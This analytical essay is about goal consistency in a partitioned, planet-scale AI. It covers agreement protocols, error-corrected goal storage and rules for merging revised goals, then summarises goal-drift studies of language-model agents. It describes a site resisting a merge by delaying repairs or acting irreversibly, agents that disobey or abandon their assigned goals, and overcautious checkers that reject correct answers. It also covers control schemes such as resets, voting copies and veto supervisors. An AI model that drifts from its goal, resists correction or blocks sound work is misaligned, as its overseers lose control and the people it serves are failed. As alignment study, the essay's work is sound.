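In the reservoir example, before the sites merged their logs, Virginia (with readings A and B) had odds of 2, or 67%, and Singapore (with B and C) had odds of ¼, or 20%. Suppose both know which sensors report to which site. When Virginia announces 67%, Singapore knows that the starting odds of 1/10 and reading B (a factor of 5) give odds of only ½, so reading A must have raised them to 2, a factor of 4. Singapore multiplies its own odds by 4 and announces 50%. Virginia works out in the same way that C supplied a factor of ½, and also arrives at 50%. After two messages, both sites have the answer that merging the logs would give.

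Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages such a conversation needs. For two agents to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer is at most

1 / (δε²)

however much each of them knows. The proof follows the average square of the agents' estimates. While they are still likely to disagree, each message raises this average by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the disagreement has to end within 1/(δε²) messages.

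To agree to within 0.1 with 90% probability, the agents need at most 1,000 messages. Sending 1,000 messages takes 78 seconds between Virginia and Singapore, at 78 milliseconds each. Between Earth and Mars at their farthest, it takes about 15 days, at 22 minutes each, so sending the relevant part of the log would be much quicker. Aaronson also showed that the messages can be as short as two bits, but the limit in his proof then rises about 3,000-fold. A planetary AI would do better with fewer, longer messages, because it has plenty of bandwidth and is slowed by the time each message takes to arrive.

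The amount of computation may also be a problem. Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is not practical. For the same accuracy as before, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion.

Agreement doesn't ensure accuracy. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignored all their evidence and both answered ½ would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Even perfect reasoners can agree on an estimate that their combined evidence would improve. In the second task above, each site gives a 50% probability that x₁ and x₂ match and knows that the other must do the same, so they agree before exchanging any messages, and announcing their estimates changes nothing. Yet one bit of raw observation from site 1 would let site 2 answer with certainty.

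*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who announce their preferred actions instead of probabilities may exchange arbitrarily many bits even when the problem can be solved with little communication. After a long partition, the sites should therefore exchange the observations behind their opinions wherever they can.

### Same goal, opposite orders

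Suppose every site has the same instruction, to add antidote to the reservoir if the probability of poison is above 40%. During the partition, the Virginia site estimates the probability at 67% and orders the waterworks to add the antidote. The Singapore site estimates it at 20% and orders the waterworks to keep the antidote valve shut. To an observer at the waterworks, two parts of the AI would seem to be in conflict, although both are applying the same rule to different readings. When the link returns and the sites share their readings, both estimate 50% and order the antidote.

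Conflicting actions therefore don't show that the sites have conflicting goals. Even sites with the same information may act differently, because a plan may assign one to act and another to hold back.

To find out whether the goals differ, an investigator could rerun Singapore's decision with Virginia's log and role. If Singapore then orders the dose, the readings or the division of work may explain the conflict. If it still refuses, and the two sites have the same clock time and random numbers, the goal, the program or the hardware must be different. The test needs complete and accurate logs. A single rerun can't prove that the goals match, because a site whose goal had changed might still order the dose if poisoned water was also bad for its new goal.

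## Copying a goal is easy; changing it while cut off is not

A cut-off site's copy of the goal can go out of date only if someone is allowed to change the goal. If no site may ever change it, the goal is a constant, like the digits of pi, which Gilbert and Lynch place outside the CAP theorem. Singapore's copy on day 88 of a blackout is then as current as Virginia's.

The exemption ends as soon as the rules allow amendments, even if nobody ever makes one. Suppose a majority of sites may amend the goal in an emergency, and in a thousand years no majority does. A cut-off site still can't be certain that its copy is current, because it would hear nothing from the other sites whether or not they had amended the goal.

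### Storing a goal for a very long time

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly for millions or even billions of years. Written texts leave out too much to do this. For example, nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. An institution that stored a whole digital mind could run it and ask what it thought about such dilemmas.

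The simplest protection against damage is repetition. Suppose the AI keeps n copies of each bit of its goal, and each copy flips with probability p between one check and the next, independently of the others. At each check, the AI takes the majority value and corrects any copy that differs. The majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. With five copies and p = 1%, this is

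10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. With three copies it is about 1 in 3,400, and with seven about 1 in 2.9 million.

Frequent checks help even more. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year and the AI compares its five copies every day, a given bit goes wrong about once in 13 billion years. A goal text of a million bits, or about 20,000 words, would acquire one wrong bit in roughly 13,000 years. For a goal stored as a network of a trillion 16-bit weights, nine copies would keep the rate to one wrong bit in about 88,000 years. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and good error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than storing whole copies does.

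The AI can also guard against errors during computation by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that the number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A calculation of 10¹⁸ operations therefore needs about one and a half times as many machines per step as one of 10¹².

None of this requires contact with other sites. Singapore could keep nine copies in different buildings and compare them throughout a blackout. The calculation fails if one event, such as an earthquake, damages most of the copies at once. Such events are rare and hard to miss, so other sites can send a fresh copy once contact returns.

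### What storage doesn't protect

Perfect storage preserves the bits, but the site that uses them may still change. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI might be able to keep its goal as a separate function that its planning software consults. Such an AI could learn anything about the world without altering that function. But humans, the one known example of general intelligence, seem to mix their values with habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI did the same, learning to run Singapore's pumps could change some of the connections that hold its values. Error correction wouldn't detect the change, because every calculation would have run correctly.

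Learning can also change the concepts that a goal uses. An AI told to protect citizens may come to classify people differently, and the same instruction would then apply to a different group.

One remedy is to prevent permanent learning in most of the site. During a partition, Singapore could keep its trained weights fixed and record everything new in its log, or it could let one copy learn while another stayed unchanged. When an unfamiliar or important decision came up, Singapore would start the unchanged copy and tell it only what it needed to know. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several such copies, informing each in a different way, and letting them discuss the answer. Singapore can do this without contacting other sites, because the saved copy doesn't change. The drawback is that the site gives up some skill.

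Even if no site changes its copy of the goal, each site has to apply it to new cases. Suppose the goal is to supply clean water to "everyone in the city", and the blackout strands 4,000 sailors in Singapore's harbour. Singapore decides that the sailors count, while Virginia, which also has stranded ships, decides that sailors don't. The two sites now disagree about what the same text requires.

For a complicated goal, *AGI and Lock-in* favours a central interpreter, as far as the speed of communication allows. The interpreter can devote many resources to getting each ruling right, and the rest of the AI can follow it. If every part of the AI interprets the goal for itself, small differences may grow into serious conflict. But a partition leaves the interpreter on only one side, so the cut-off sites need their own interpreters, whose rulings they should treat as provisional. When a ruling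 is doubtful, a site can choose an act that does little harm under either reading. For example, giving water to the sailors would waste only a little of it if they turned out not to count.

It can be hard to distinguish a reasonable new reading from a change of values. Finnveden and colleagues would suspect a change in any of these cases:

- The new judgement plainly contradicts the original text.
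- An unchanged copy reads an accurate summary of the new reasoning and is confident that it breaks a rule.
- The judgement depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

Singapore could run the last test during a blackout by giving ten fresh copies the same case file, with its contents in a different order for each copy. The ruling is unreliable if the copies disagree, and it may still be wrong if they agree, because the same bad argument could have persuaded all of them.

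Keeping a goal constant also preserves any mistakes in it. If the designers wrote "protect the fishing fleet" and forgot to include the fish, error correction would preserve the omission for a million years. Formation Research, which studies how features of the world could become permanent, agrees that digital systems could preserve values this well and considers it a danger. Its proposals include adding random errors to such a system and restarting it at regular intervals. But restarting from a saved copy would restore the same goal, so it would end a bad regime only if someone else took control in the meantime. Formation Research also acknowledges that built-in restarts would fail against a system that could redesign itself.

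*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as votes or moral reflection. An AI of this kind could correct its goal, but because the goal would no longer be fixed, a cut-off site could miss a change.

### Two revisions in one blackout

Suppose the AI has to weigh H, the health of people alive now, against F, the state of the fisheries that later generations will need. Its goal is to make

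H + wF

as large as possible, and w starts at 1. The failure from the Raft example then leaves Virginia, Frankfurt and São Paulo on one side and Singapore and Sydney on the other.

Virginia's side watches a cod stock collapse and recommends w = 3. Singapore's side lives through a famine and recommends w = 0.5. Both have reasoned carefully about what they saw. The table shows which value of w each side would follow under four policies. The merge rule in the last row takes the plain average of the original value and all the recommendations a site has received.

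| Policy | Virginia's side | Singapore's side | After the repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid revision | 1 | 1 | 1 for both | Mistakes in the goal are permanent |
| Require a majority | 3 | 1 | 3 for both | A cut-off site may serve an old goal |
| Allow forks | 3 | 0.5 | 3 and 0.5 | One AI has become two |
| Merge by a fixed rule | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 for both | Mistakes in the rule are permanent |

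Forbidding changes to the goal keeps every site available and every copy current. This suits a goal the designers are sure about, or one general enough to leave room for correcting mistakes in applying it.

A majority vote prevents conflicting revisions, but Singapore continues to work with w = 1. It might keep licensing trawlers while Virginia tries to bring them all in.

A long delay before each revision takes effect removes most of this problem. Suppose every revision takes effect exactly one year after the majority adopts it. If Singapore loses contact today, any revision it misses is at least a year from taking effect, so Singapore can rely on its copy for a year. After an 88-day blackout, it would still learn of the revision before the change was due, and all the sites would switch on the same date by their own clocks. A site cut off for more than a year would know from its calendar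 that its copy might be out of date, and could avoid acts that a revised goal might forbid. Such a delay would not work for the current plan, which may have to change within the hour, but a change of goal can usually wait unless the old goal is doing serious harm.

If the AI allows forks, the repair doesn't end the disagreement. Both sides can have identical logs and still differ sixfold in how much they value the fisheries. They could bargain, but they would do so as two agents and would no longer be the single agency in Bostrom's definition.

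### Rules for merging two goals

Suppose the merge rule kept the version with the latest timestamp. If Virginia revised the goal on day 59 and Singapore on day 60, both sides would end up with Singapore's w = 0.5. The whole AI would adopt a goal that Singapore chose without knowing about the cod, and Virginia's reasoning would be discarded because it finished a day earlier. A side that wanted its version to win could reissue it just before the link returned.

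Averaging uses both revisions, but it needs weights. Counting the two sides equally gives (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75. Counting each of the five sites equally gives (3 × 3 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 2. The AI could also weight each side by the amount of evidence it had seen or the number of people it served. The two numbers don't determine which weighting is right, so the designers would have to choose one beforehand.

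The result also depends on how the goal is written. Multiplying a goal by a positive constant doesn't change which act is best, so H + 3F is the same goal as ⅓H + F, and H + 0.5F is the same as 2H + F. Averaging the weights on H, ⅓ and 2, gives 7/6, which corresponds to w = 6/7, or about 0.86. This average puts less weight on the fisheries than on people's health, while the earlier one put more, although both came from the same two goals.

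Averaging in pairs also makes the result depend on the order of merging. If three sites recommend 3, 0.5 and 1, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 1.375, while starting with the last two gives 1.875. Merging needs to be associative, so the sites should keep every recommendation in their logs and take one average at the end. Goals written as text may not have an average, because there is no midpoint between banning an act and requiring it.

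The AI could instead merge the reasons for the revisions and work out the goal again. Call the original goal G₀, the set of observations and arguments E, and the fixed rule R. Each site follows

goal = R(G₀, E)

During the partition, Virginia and Singapore have different evidence, so their goals may differ. After the repair, they merge their evidence as they did the reservoir readings. Each then applies R to the original goal and gets the same answer.

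This works only if R always gives the same output for the same input and ignores the order in which the evidence arrived. Ordinary learning often doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose each site instead moves w halfway towards each recommendation as it receives it. Virginia receives 3 first and moves from 1 to 2. After the repair, it receives Singapore's 0.5 and moves to 1.25. Singapore receives 0.5 first and moves from 1 to 0.75, then receives 3 and moves to 1.875. Both sites now have all the evidence, so none remains that could bring them together. Training a neural network usually resembles this halfway rule, because each batch of examples adjusts the weights left by the previous batches.

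The sites could return to w = 1, sort the recommendations by a fixed rule and learn from them again. They would then agree on either w = 1.25 or w = 1.875, depending only on which sorting rule the designers chose. The AI would have one goal, but that goal would fail the order test for drift.

A site may also not want to merge. If Virginia has fully adopted w = 2, it can predict that merging will probably lower w, which would be a loss by its current standard. It would then have a reason to delay repairing the cable, or to make its fishing ban irreversible before the merge.

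To avoid this, the designers could make the rule itself the goal. Each site would aim at whatever R gives when applied to all the evidence anywhere, and its current w would be an estimate of that answer. Singapore's evidence would then improve Virginia's estimate, so Virginia would want to hear it. Revising w would be a kind of learning that left the goal unchanged, so every site could again hold the same goal without exchanging messages. The sites should still avoid irreversible acts that depend on an estimate the others haven't seen. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes something similar for space colonies that meet again after developing separately. Before parting, they would all store an algorithm to settle any differences in how they pursue their shared goal.

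The hard part is then choosing R. A rule that weighed moral arguments well would be much harder to write than one that combined recommendations for w, which are numbers. A corrupted site could also fill the log with arguments for w = 100. Limiting each site's influence would help, but that means choosing weights again.

### Does distance split a superintelligence?

Some writers on superintelligence think it would break up however carefully its designers planned. For n parts of a mind to all work closely together, each pair needs a link, which makes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 45 for ten parts and 499,500 for a thousand. Signals between distant parts are also slow. A large AI must therefore let its parts think and act by themselves, and a part with authority to act usually does better than one that waits for orders, as armies have found in the field. But each part has a local task and learns from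 its own surroundings, and the centre can't follow everything it does. In time, on this view, the parts become agents with their own purposes. Something similar can happen in a body, where some cells become cancerous even though all of them descend from one cell.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Soldiers disobey partly because evolution gave them an interest in protecting their own lives and families, which an AI's sites need not have. Cancer begins with changes to a cell's genes, but digital checks can make copying errors extremely rare. Ant colonies, where workers mostly leave reproduction to a queen, seem to have much less conflict than human organizations, though probably still some.

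Supporters of the argument answer that the sites have to adapt to unexpected conditions, and that a site that has adapted is no longer an exact copy. Opponents argue that saved copies, checks and resets can keep such a system united. Shulman discussed the control of emulated human brains in 2010, and *AGI and Lock-in* sets out a scheme for AI systems in general. In this scheme, an institution returns each system to a well-tested state as often as the system's work allows. If a task needs long experience, copies with less experience supervise the system and block any act that looks catastrophic. If drift is random, many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in about one vote in 1,100.

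A cut-off site can do all of this from its own store of copies. The vote helps much less if all nine have read the same misleading argument, and a site that resets every day can't learn a skill that takes a month. Finnveden and colleagues add that resetting minds could be gravely wrong if they can be harmed.

The institution can test a copy in a simulated crisis, but some situations, perhaps including a blackout, take too many resources to simulate. To find out how the Singapore site would behave after 88 days alone, testers would have to generate 88 days of realistic events for a copy that thinks as fast as the original. Critics also point out that someone must check the inspectors, and that harm may spread before an inspection ends. A supervisor that only has to veto dangerous acts has an easier job than one that has to understand everything, but it may still be too slow.

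The pressure to let sites act freely also depends on competition. If two AIs were fighting over a planet, the one with more independent parts might win. A singleton has no rival, so it can accept sites that are slower or less skilled than they could be, which may be better than losing its unity.

The fragmentation argument shows that distant sites must act alone for some time, but not that their goals must change in that time. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, though they are less sure of this than of its ability to preserve information. Whether a site's goals drift depends largely on how often it resets and what it keeps when it does.

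### Goal drift in language-model agents

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) had language models run a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received emails and news articles favoring the other goal, but no direct order to switch.

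The researchers first recorded what share of its budget each agent put into suitable stocks without pressure. The drift score was how far that share fell under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score was 1. They ran each test with 20 random seeds.

When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

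In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions, much as a site might take on a local task during a blackout. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Even after as many as 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put its budget into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. But an agent with a 1% chance of drift per run would still produce 240 clean runs about one time in eleven.

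To find the cause of the drift, the researchers first replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell, so length alone didn't explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with gibberish, drift rose with the number of replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

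Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every model they tried except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal, and showed them its whole record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record also included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned. Several others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones their predecessor had bought.

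If the Singapore site resets to its saved weights and then gives the fresh copy all its old notes, the notes may bring the drift back. The site should probably pass on its observations but not its record of past decisions, except where a task requires that record.

Another of their tests resembles an amendment to the goal. A model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions and let it continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models adopted it. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other, not a mixture.

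Copies with identical weights and instructions can therefore pursue opposite goals if their histories differ. A fresh copy in Virginia would probably follow amended instructions, while a copy in Singapore with a long history of working under the old ones might ignore them. After the network is repaired, sending Singapore the new instructions may not be enough, and the site may also need to start a new copy.

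In a second simulation, agents were told to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue, while messages and patients' deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. After taking over from a drifted agent, most models recovered much better than they had in the trading test. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices may explain this. Drift here would have meant treating the sickest patients first, so a high drift score shows disobedience but not necessarily harm.

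Agents may also drift towards values from their training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with instructions that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the instructions, and each setting was run ten times. One set of instructions told the agent to save time by not rechecking users' credentials, while the comments argued for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini had disobeyed in every run, but it kept to instructions that favoured security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the general pattern, because comments persuaded it to give up privacy. The codebases were small and the choices somewhat artificial.

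If a singleton's sites behaved like this, both the goal text and their trained weights would guide them. An attacker who couldn't alter Singapore's copy of the text could instead send that site messages appealing to a value it had learned in training.

These experiments cover dozens of steps, whereas a site making a thousand decisions a second would make billions during a planetary blackout. They also test goals given in instructions, mostly in choices between two options.

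*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. A site with commitment drift needs to see its goal again. With binding drift, a site may remember that it must keep one port open but shut that port by mistake, so it needs a record of which port the order refers to.

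A site with a narrow job can also put that job ahead of the goal it serves. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that check other agents' answers and reject correct ones, because they put too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. Similarly, a site that checks drinking water might keep the pumps off when the water is safe, because it isn't certain.

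*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still lack an agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. Suppose Singapore returns from a blackout in which it gave food much more weight than the other sites did. It may have drifted or learned from the famine. If the other sites reset it without reading its log, they could lose evidence they need to revise their own view. They could instead give Singapore's observations to several fresh copies, in different orders, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.
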